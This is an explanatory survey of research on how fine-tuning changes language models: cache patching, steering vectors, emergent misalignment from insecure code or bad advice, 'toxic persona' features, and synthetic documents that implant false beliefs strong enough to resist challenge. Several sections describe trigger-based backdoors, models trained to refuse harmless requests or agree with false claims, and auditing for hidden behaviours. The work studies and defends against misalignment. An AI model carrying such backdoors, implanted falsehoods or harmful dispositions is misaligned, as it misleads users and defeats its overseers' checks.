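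Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, examined this division more closely. In each attention layer, every token produces a key and a value. The model compares a later token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much weight to give each of their values, then combines the weighted values. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the model stores them in a key-value cache and reuses them for each new token. In a standard transformer, the prompt can influence the later tokens of the answer only through this cache.

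The researchers gave an unmodified base model the cache that a fine-tuned model had produced from the same prompt. If the base model then shows the new behaviour, the cache is enough to cause it. They also gave the fine-tuned model the base model's cache, to test whether the new behaviour persisted. In separate conditions, the swapped cache covered the whole prompt except its last token, the whole prompt, or the prompt and the answer so far.

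They repeated this for 12 tasks in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, using LoRA. The tasks fell into three groups:

- Conventions were ways of responding, such as always answering in German, writing in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, or reasoning step by step when told to give only the answer.
- Dispositions were emergent misalignment, which the researchers produced with three kinds of bad advice, and agreement with false claims about geography.
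- Capabilities were skills such as extracting records into a structured format called JSON, turning requests into formal trees (semantic parsing), and transcribing the pronunciation of Georgian and Hungarian words.

The table shows where most of the results fell.

| | Fine-tuned model needs its own cache | Fine-tuned model does not need its own cache |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned cache produces the behaviour in the base model | German, lowercase, refusal, misalignment, agreement with false claims; step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
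| Fine-tuned cache does not produce the behaviour in the base model | Misalignment in the Qwen models, when the last prompt token keeps its own cache | JSON extraction, semantic parsing, Georgian and Hungarian pronunciation |

Conventions and dispositions mostly transferred through the processed prompt. For example, a base model answered in German when it received the fine-tuned model's cache. Some transfers were incomplete, and the lowercase habit reached only about 48 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. After training on bad medical advice, the same model gave misaligned answers 7.2 percent of the time, and its cache for the prompt and answer raised the base model's rate from zero to 4.8 percent.

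Capabilities mostly depended on using the fine-tuned weights during generation, but the cache transferred some of the pronunciation skill. Replacing the cache for both the prompt and the answer also disrupted JSON extraction and semantic parsing. However, 17 to 41 percent of the semantic parsing replies collapsed into repetition, so some of the loss on that task reflects a broken model.

These results rule out one simple kind of output filter for the conventions. If fine-tuning had only changed how the last layers turn each new vector into words, the base model would not have answered in German, because its own last layers still produced the words. But the cache holds keys and values from every layer, so changes to the late layers could still matter by altering how the model processes the prompt.

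### How learning rate changes the result

The main experiments used a learning rate of 0.00001, but Loos and Eberle also varied it for the German task in Qwen2.5-7B. At every rate they tried with LoRA, up to 0.0002, the fine-tuned model's cache made the base model answer in German 78 to 97 percent of the time. The learning rate did affect whether the fine-tuned model depended on that cache. When given the base model's cache for all but the last prompt token, models fine-tuned at rates up to 0.00001 stopped answering in German, while those fine-tuned at 0.0001 and 0.0002 still answered in German in 64 and 86 percent of replies, respectively.

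Full fine-tuning followed the same pattern at lower learning rates. With the base model's cache, the fine-tuned model still answered in German in 60 to 62 percent of replies at a rate of 0.00001 and in 97 percent at 0.00003. At the higher rate, the base model answered in German only 21 percent of the time when given the fine-tuned model's cache. The behaviour had largely moved from processing the prompt to writing the answer.

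For this task, full fine-tuning behaved like LoRA at roughly eight times the learning rate. This may help explain why Sharma and Trivedi's fully fine-tuned models kept refusing under such deep stitches. Stronger training may build a behaviour into more of the network, so the model no longer depends on one set of altered activations. But the learning rate did not change the result for the most resistant capabilities. Even at 0.0001, the fine-tuned cache produced no JSON extraction or semantic parsing in the base model.

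### Behaviour stored at fixed tokens

When Loos and Eberle replaced the cache one token at a time, the output distributions often shifted suddenly at a few positions, mainly in the system prompt (the model's general instructions) and the chat template (the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the assistant's reply). The last token of the prompt was especially important for dispositions.

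These tokens were the same in every training example, so fine-tuning can attach a behaviour to them that they will carry into conversations on other subjects. Loos and Eberle report that an earlier paper, *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (Zhao, Wu and others, 2026), found this in misaligned models. Restoring the base model's cache at all positions before the user's question made the models' answers aligned again. It also made a model that had learned to give terse answers write long ones.

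In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models under different system prompts and then restored the base model's residual stream at one layer at a time, at selected tokens. Restoring it in the middle layers had the largest effect. Behaviours that stayed tied to their training prompt depended more on the tokens of the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn. Behaviours that spread to other prompts depended more on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, which the researchers attribute to a default persona shared across contexts.

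Tokens near the answer also matter for behaviour that isn't harmful. In Laubrock's models, most of the difference between the versions before and after assistant training lay at the token positions after the text they were judging. The final position alone accounted for between one-third and two-thirds of the difference. So even when a behaviour depends on the last tokens of the prompt, it may not depend on the last layers of the network.

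### Changes in the middle layers

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested more directly whether the later layers alone can cause misalignment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, on bad financial advice. During training, they penalised changes in 20 features at layer 20 that they had linked to misalignment. This reduced misalignment at first, but it returned with more training, reaching about 32 percent in one model.

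They then replaced that model's layer 20 activation with the base model's for each token it generated. Its misalignment rate fell to zero, with no incoherent answers and 2 percent refusals, even though layers 21 to 32 kept their fine-tuned weights. Those layers evidently needed a signal from earlier layers to produce the harmful answers.

Misalignment can appear at about its usual rate without any change to the weights of the last 12 layers. When the researchers froze layers 21 to 32 and trained without the penalty, the misalignment rate was 38 percent, compared with 40 percent when they trained every layer. This does not show what ordinary training does, because freezing the late layers might have forced the model to learn a different solution.

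Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each model, they selected the five attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) that moved the base model's activations furthest in a misaligned direction. Three of the five heads were the same in all three models, and they were in layers 18 and 21, counting from zero.

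They then replaced the outputs of the five selected heads with the base model's, and did the same for random heads from the same layers as a comparison.

| Harmful answers (percent) | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Five selected heads restored | 22.9 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| Random heads restored | 33.5 | 55.3 | 42.6 |

These heads clearly matter, though the test used only nine prompts. Haseeb and Tahir searched only the heads below layer 23, so the experiment cannot show that the middle layers matter more than the late ones. The selected heads may also have changed their output because they received altered activations from earlier layers.

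*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) compares layers across the whole depth of a 16-layer Llama model and reports that the model's preference for helpful and harmless answers is concentrated around layer 8. This is weaker evidence than it appears. Copying the tuned model's complete residual stream into the base model at the last layer should reproduce nearly all of the tuned model's preferences. If copying it has little effect, the two models barely differ on the measure, and a much larger effect at the middle layers may come from mixing their activations.

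Two studies of how models respond to cues in a prompt give better evidence that training adjusts mechanisms the base model already has. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) describes swapping attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, between two versions of a model. Swapping them in the middle layers transferred much of the difference in how the two versions followed cues, while answers to questions without cues stayed correct. In each of 80 comparisons, six randomly chosen layers from elsewhere transferred less than 30 percent of the difference.

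*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention heads involved in sycophancy before and after instruction tuning. Nine of the ten most influential late heads were the same in both versions, and the late heads' effect sizes had a correlation of 0.96 between versions. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model (0.116 compared with 0.051). In this case, training mainly strengthened the early heads and changed the late ones little.

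## Why does training on narrow data change answers to unrelated prompts?

A model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of one kind often changes its answers on subjects those examples never mention. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a case from earlier work in which a model trained to give bird names from the nineteenth century began to answer other questions as if it lived in that century. The best-supported explanation is that fine-tuning often adds nearly the same vector to the model's activations on every input. The vector makes the training answers more probable, and a narrow dataset contains no examples where adding it would make the correct answer less probable.

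This supports the filter view's claim that the change is broad, but not its claim about late layers, since these vectors tend to work best in early or middle layers. A fixed vector can also carry specific content if it appears only at certain words, so finding one doesn't show whether the model has learned a filter or a fact.

### One vector for many inputs

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that act on what their training examples imply, even when none of those examples is in the prompt. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, which they report has 46 layers, on three main tasks.

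| Task | Training examples | Test | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk attitude | Choices between two options, always the risky one or always the safe one, without labels | Does the model identify itself as risky or safe? | 22 |
| Function | Inputs and outputs of 3x + 2, under a random six-letter name | Can the model describe the function in words and code? | 2 |
| City | Distances and directions from a codename such as "City 12345" to other cities | Can the model name the real city, here Tokyo, and answer questions about it? | 15 |

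The researchers trained LoRA adapters of rank 64 either in the MLPs of every layer or in a single layer's output matrix, which holds the value vectors. On risk attitude, an adapter in one layer between about 20 and 30 did as well as adapters in every layer. On the other two tasks, the best single-layer adapters passed the test much more often than the model with adapters in every layer, which almost completely failed it.

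To see what the single-layer adapters had learned, Wang, Engels and colleagues recorded the vector that each one added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They compared the directions of these vectors using cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Nearly all of the 780 pairs among the 40 vectors had a similarity close to 1 or −1. These adapters used essentially one direction, although a rank-64 adapter can use 64 independent ones.

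The comparison ignores length and sign, so it doesn't show that the adapters added the same amount at every token. A stricter test is whether a fixed vector, added equally at every token, can replace the adapter. Vectors trained from scratch this way did as well as LoRA or better on all three tasks. Fixed vectors extracted from the adapters also worked on the function task in the early layers, but less reliably. An adapter may therefore also learn how much of the vector to add at each token.

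Some of the vectors were easy to interpret. For the model trained on safe choices, the logit lens gave high scores to words such as "cautious" and "lowering", along with "clarinet", which has no obvious connection to caution. The vectors for the function and city tasks did not decode into meaningful words.

Fixed vectors can also replace adapters in image and video generators. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a LoRA of the same size had no detectable advantage over fixed steering vectors. Random vectors of the same length made the images worse, so the vectors' direction mattered.

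### When a vector carries a specific fact

Wang, Engels and colleagues added the trained vector for risk attitude only at the last token before the answer, where it could affect any question. They added the vectors for the function and the city only at the tokens of the codename.

A vector at the codename leads the model to treat "City 12345" as Tokyo, so it can answer questions about the city that the training examples never covered. A prompt without the codename never receives the vector, so its answer stays the same. In this case, the model has learned a changed fact rather than a filter. The vector works best at layer 2 or 15, which fits this explanation because most of the network comes after those layers and can retrieve information the model already has about Tokyo or arithmetic.

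However, the researchers chose where to add these vectors. An ordinary adapter can add vectors anywhere in a text, and the adapters for the function and the city also added vectors along the same line on the Trafalgar passage. These adapters may have added much more at the codename than elsewhere, but the similarity figures don't measure this.

There also seems to be no single correct vector for a given fact. The difference between the model's activations on the real name and on the codename also worked as a steering vector in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low similarity to it. For the functions, vectors trained with different random seeds were not very similar to each other either.

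### A fixed vector with a conditional effect

A fixed vector can have different effects on different prompts. In a fourth task, Wang, Engels and colleagues trained Gemma to choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. Always adding the same vector at the last token was enough for almost perfect accuracy on new prompts of the same kind.

Attention offers an explanation, because it scores each earlier token by multiplying the last token's query q by that token's key k. If the added vector shifts the query by d, the score becomes

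(q + d) · k = q · k + d · k

Suppose d · k is 5 for the trigger and 0 for every other token. When the trigger is present, the fine-tuned model attends to it strongly and picks up whatever its value vector carries, such as a push towards risk. When the trigger is absent, the shift has no effect. To test this, the researchers restored the base model's queries at the last token in every layer, and the trigger stopped working.

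The model did not generalise from this training to reporting that it had a backdoor, though. Both the fixed vector and LoRA scored lower on that test than the original model. The result shows that a constant internal change can produce a narrow change in behaviour, so measuring how broad a change is requires testing the model's answers as well as its activations. The result doesn't show that the task is impossible for a fixed vector, since LoRA failed too.

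### Traces on unrelated text

If fine-tuning adds a similar vector everywhere, that vector should be detectable on text unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests this on 33 fine-tuned models built from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from generated documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, and six had learned to give hints about a secret word. The last had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

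The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its base on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, then averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. The opening tokens of a passage contain little that could call up the training topic, but when the researchers decoded the differences into words, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data.

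They also scaled up each difference and added it back to the fine-tuned model while it answered 20 everyday requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model wrote about a cat-themed coffee, and a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about tripling the risk for higher returns. These answers exaggerate the models' ordinary behaviour, because the researchers used the highest strength at which the text stayed coherent.

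To measure how much the differences reveal, the researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required naming the broad topic, and higher grades required details such as the specific false facts.

| What the agent received | Prompts it could send to the models | Graded 2 or more (percent) | Graded 4 or more (percent) |
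|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39 | 1 |

The agent learned more from the differences alone than from 50 prompts to the models. The traces also appear in the output. *Diff Mining*, which compares only the scores two models give to possible next words, identifies the training topic from unrelated text better than earlier methods.

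The researchers suspected that the vector was a form of overfitting. To test this in three small models, they replaced only the part of each activation that lay along the vector with the corresponding part from the base model. All three models then predicted their fine-tuning documents less well, so the vector had helped with those documents. Two of them predicted ordinary web text better after the replacement. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, the effect on web text was no larger than when the same replacement was made along control directions.

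Mixing unrelated data into the training weakened the traces. The researchers added different amounts of web text to the same 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding one web passage for every ten documents reduced the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade was above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, even the smallest addition removed the traces, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

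### What narrowly trained research models can show

Much of the evidence about fine-tuning comes from models trained on a single kind of example, because researchers then know what the model was supposed to learn. This narrow training left detectable traces, but ordinary assistant training, which covers many subjects and tasks, left little or no detectable trace in the same tests. A narrow dataset may therefore make the internal change simpler and easier to find than it would be in a commercial assistant, which is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from these models.

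The training format also matters. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests a method that keeps only the strongest direction in each matrix of weight changes. The method isolated the hidden behaviour well in models trained on generated documents, but did little better than the baseline in models that had learned the same kinds of behaviour from example conversations.

These results are still relevant to someone who corrects a single fact. A developer who trains only on a few hundred statements about Sydney is using the kind of dataset that leaves strong traces. We should expect the model to drift towards the subject of Australian capitals even on unrelated prompts, whether or not it has learned the new fact. Adding unrelated text to the training data should reduce that drift.

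### Harmful answers from insecure code

Emergent misalignment is the most studied case of narrow training changing a model's answers to unrelated prompts. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of new coding requests. It also gave harmful answers to 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to these questions, and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave them about 50 percent of the time.

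Training on secure code did not cause broad misalignment. Training on the same insecure code did not cause it either when the user had asked for that code, for example to teach a class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but did not show the same broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intention the answers seem to reveal matters more than the code itself.

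The same effect appeared when the training data had almost no harmful content. Researchers instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then removed the instruction and trained another copy on the 14,927 results, which often included numbers such as 666. That copy gave harmful answers mainly when the questions had the same structure as the training prompts. Models trained on insecure code also gave more harmful answers when they had to answer in the form of code. The harmful answers therefore covered many subjects but depended on format, and one would not expect this from a single vector of constant strength alone.

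The effect does not depend on assistant training. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had only been trained to predict text. This model answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a small web application. It often gave harmful answers there, although some were hard to tell apart from insecure code.

### How robust is the effect?

Some later results are less clear. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the original coding data. The versions trained on insecure code gave harmful answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, while those trained on the same code presented as educational did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. Betley and colleagues found the opposite order.

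In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. A harmful-answer rate is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to that of a matched model trained on good examples, like the Canberra control for the Sydney model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) includes such controls in a benchmark of eight harmful behaviours. It also cites evidence that the measured rate for identical answers can change substantially with a different judge or threshold.

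*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces the effect but finds it brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

The effect has appeared in too many models and datasets to be an accident of one experiment. But its size depends heavily on the data and the test, so a figure such as 20 percent applies only to the setup that produced it.

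### A shared direction for harmful answers

If different harmful datasets teach the same general lesson, they should produce similar vectors. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues subtracted a misaligned model's average activation on its aligned answers from its average on its misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model's activations made the model misaligned, and removing it from several differently trained models made them more aligned. Directions from different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, which is strong agreement because random vectors with thousands of coordinates would have a similarity close to 0.

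The datasets in those comparisons had a lot in common, though. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the harmful advice on medicine, finance and sports all comes as answers to people seeking advice. They repeated the analysis with data in other formats, including advice they had rewritten as code. One of the datasets contained no harmful advice, only unpopular tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

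| Base model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

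Format affected the direction as much as harmfulness did. The direction for medical advice was more similar to the one for odd opinions about music than to the one for the same medical advice written as code. The code versions also produced about half as much misalignment on average.

Removing a direction gave a similar result. The OLMo model trained on bad medical advice gave harmful answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing that model's own direction reduced this to 1.30 percent, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 percent. A comparison with random directions would show whether the rise is related to insecure code. Either way, the insecure-code direction did not control misalignment in general.

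The evidence therefore supports a shared direction among similar datasets, but counts against a single direction for all harmful training. The shared direction is still more general than a changed fact, because bad medical advice and bad financial advice have no facts in common.

### Persona features

We can also describe this shift in terms of concepts the model already had. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Each dataset caused broad misalignment, but matching sets of correct answers did not.

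To find the cause, the researchers, who worked at OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, here 2.1 million. They trained it on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations on text from the model's original training, so the features describe concepts from before the fine-tuning. The search then had three steps:

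1. They ran the models on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features with the largest average increase.
2. They added each of these features to the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while the text stayed coherent.
3. They subtracted those ten features from the misaligned models to see whether the harmful answers declined, which they did.

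The most effective feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to make a chatbot play such a character. Its increase after fine-tuning separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. It rose even when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, which was too few to produce any harmful answers on the test. Visible misalignment required about 25 percent bad examples for health advice and 75 percent for code.

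This procedure selects features because they can cause misalignment, so we should expect the final ten to do so. Subtracting them also reduces misalignment in models trained on different subjects, which is better evidence of their role. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm. Adding one of these caused factual errors, while adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors. The tendency to give harmful answers is therefore partly separate from the tendency to give false ones, and a model trained to say that Sydney is the capital of Australia could acquire either, both or neither.

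Open-weight models give similar results. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examined four of them and found that adding a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

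Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before fine-tuning. He ran the unmodified Qwen model on identical answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. He collected the differences in activations separately for four subjects, and they occupied overlapping sets of directions. Adding them to the unmodified model produced harmful answers up to 45.4 percent of the time, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

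When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, harmful answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was trained on, so the experiment does not show that the broad effect can be removed without also blocking the narrow one. All of these results come from one model.

The word "persona" may also overstate how much a model's character changes. Li, Dai and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models that were only told to be evil. The fine-tuned models became less harmful as prompts moved further from their training data, while the others showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

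The original behaviour seems to survive fine-tuning. The OpenAI group took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 percent. The same amount of training on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, reduced it to 0.5 percent. By the reasoning Jain and colleagues applied to their counting models, such a quick recovery suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed the original behaviour without deleting it. The length effect in *An Emergent Mirage* is a reason to treat the speed of recovery with some caution.

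### Why the general solution is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad advice about medicine and nothing else. Part of the reason that it usually doesn't is visible in the arithmetic of a single training step. Take one weight matrix W that receives an activation x, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. A plain gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights by

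ΔW = −η g xᵀ

On a different prompt, with activation x′, this change adds

ΔW x′ = −η (x · x′) g

The added vector always lies along g, whatever the new prompt is about. The prompt affects only the vector's size and sign, through the overlap between x′ and the training activation. Real training combines many such steps from different examples, so the combined change may not lie along a single direction. But when all the examples require a similar change, their gradients tend to point in similar directions.

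Suppose an activation has three numbers, which represent the advice format, medicine and finance. A medical question is (3, 1, 0) and a financial question is (3, 0, 1). The medical question's overlap (dot product) is 10 with itself and 9 with the financial question, so a training step on the medical question would affect the financial answer 90 percent as much as the medical one. The answer to a question that shares neither the format nor the subject would not change.

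To avoid this, the update would have to respond to medicine while cancelling the shared format. The plain update responds to an input in proportion to the input's overlap with (3, 1, 0), a vector of length 3.2. The smallest vector with the same effect on the medical question and none on the financial one is about (1.6, 5.3, −4.7), which has length 7.3. This narrow solution is more than twice as large, and nothing in a purely medical dataset rewards it. Adding good financial advice to the training data would reward it, which may be why mixing in other data helps.

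Experiments with full models support the same conclusion. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) used measures of efficiency and stability to show that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for narrow solutions, this time by varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, hoping that some runs would learn the advice equally well with less broad misalignment. None did so to a meaningful extent, and the small differences between runs shrank as the researchers collected more answers. This shows that it is hard to avoid the general solution by changing the learning-rate schedule, but all the runs used the same narrow data, so nothing in the training favored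 the narrow solution.

The arithmetic also predicts that the effect is strongest on prompts that the base model represents much like the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues tested this with 822 prompts and 12 combinations of model and dataset. For each prompt, they measured the distance between the base model's activation and the average activation on the training prompts. The rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the base models' answers.

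The relationship for individual prompts is weaker than this suggests, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. For the three advice datasets, the prompts nearest the training data were also the most open-ended, and open-ended prompts leave more room for a harmful answer. Open-endedness does not explain the result for insecure code, where it was not strongly related to distance in this way. Distance also did not predict how harmfulness changed when the researchers reworded a question or added random tokens to it, so overlap with the training data explains only part of the variation in harmfulness.

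How well a model already knows a task may also affect how far the effects of narrow training spread. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) reports that, in a synthetic setting, bad training in one domain spread further to others when the model had already learned the task well. The paper suggests that a well-learned task uses the same computations in every domain, so changing them in one domain changes them in all.

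A change that is easier to learn does not necessarily appear sooner. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) followed 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters through training. Broad misalignment appeared late, after the models had nearly mastered the narrow task. A second set of experiments used medical data, and stopping early there avoided the spread to untruthful answers in 67 percent of cases.

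Betley and colleagues saw a similar order in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Models trained on secure and insecure code first diverged in their coding, then in their answers on other subjects at around step 40. But coding performance continued to improve after that point, so they doubt that early stopping is a simple remedy. A developer who stops in time may get a narrower model, but it will have learned the intended task less completely.

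## When does fine-tuning teach a fact that the model can use?

Fine-tuning can teach a model a specific false fact well enough for the model to use it in calculations and defend it in an argument. This works best when the training texts present the fact in many different settings and the fact contradicts little that the model already knows. Models trained on narrower material often learn to repeat a fact but not to reason with it. But their weights may still store the fact, so a failure to use it doesn't prove that the model learned only a habit of answering.

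### Training on documents from an invented world

Synthetic document fine-tuning implants a claim by training a model on many generated documents that present it as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it in *Believe It or Not* to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. The facts had four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
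| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Recent event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Some of the training data |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

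For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. A language model then listed document types (such as news articles and textbooks), generated ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them once. The researchers mixed the resulting 40,000 documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web documents and trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on the mixture.

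The researchers compared this method with two others. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts that argued for the false fact, and they used the most effective one. For direct weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which calculates a change to the MLP weights that links a subject to a new object. AlphaEdit works on single sentences, so they had to break each description into separate claims. This put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, so its poor results are weak evidence of how well it changes a simple fact such as a country's capital.

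### Using and defending a false fact

Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth, which is how closely an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from the model's original training. Its three parts are generality, robustness and internal representation.

In the generality tests, the researchers gave the model tasks related to a false fact without asking about the fact itself. One of the false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For this one, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false temperature or the true one, and skipped unclear answers.

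Models trained on documents and prompted models usually relied on the false fact in such tasks. The egregious facts were the main exception. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to use the false fact. Scores for events after the training cutoff are less informative because the original model's answers often already fit the false versions.

To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up, but document-trained models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade Claude, citing details from their training. In Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking did not consistently weaken six implanted facts.

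There is good evidence that the document-trained models were not simply playing along with their documents. The researchers told a model without this training to pretend that the false fact was true. It did well on ordinary questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the document-trained models did well on both.

The egregious facts were much more fragile. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This resembles the behaviour of the model that named Berlin as Chile's capital and the peso as the currency used there. Plausibility predicted success fairly well across the 24 facts. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer explained about 60 percent of the variation in most measures.

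The variety of the documents mattered as much as their number. The researchers kept the number at 40,000 but varied how many distinct prompts they used to generate the documents. At one extreme, all of them were paraphrases of a single description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on the generality tests. A model trained on a few hundred rewordings of "Australia's capital is Sydney" would therefore probably name Sydney as the capital but not infer that parliament sits there.

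Implanting the false facts usually took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Ten passes through the data were enough for even a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, to implant them well, but one pass was not. A very simple change to the weights can therefore give a model a detailed and specific belief.

### What probes find in the activations

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the models represented the false facts as true. They trained probes on the activations at layer 35 of the 70-billion-parameter model, using 200 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. An implanted fact passed only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the correct answer as false. Most facts passed, apart from the egregious ones.

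But prompted models also passed, even though they often abandoned the same facts under pressure. Passing is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change, since a suitable prompt alone can make a model pass.

In a second, stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects without training the model on them. They trained each probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 subjects, then tested it on the remaining one. These probes could learn any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. They identified most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the training data ends and three of the five about recent events before that cutoff.

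The facts that the probes flagged may still have been beliefs in every practical sense. The researchers found that one probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, which could affect those features even if the model believed the facts.

Results for smaller models are more mixed. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports probe results for Llama 3 models with three and eight billion parameters, trained on three egregiously false claims. For each one, the probe assigned probabilities to the target claim and to 20 related claims that should become more likely if it were true. The target's probability always rose, but in the larger model the probabilities of the related claims often changed little. After the larger model was trained on wrong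 baking instructions, for example, the target rose from 0.09 to 0.47, while the related claims fell by 0.02 on average. In the smaller model, the same training raised the related claims by an average of 0.27. These averages are rough because each set has only 20 claims, but they suggest that a model can accept a claim more readily than its consequences.

None of these tests shows conclusively what a model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers who implant a belief must check for it with the same tools they use for any other belief. The test results could also be explained by role-play or sensitivity to context.

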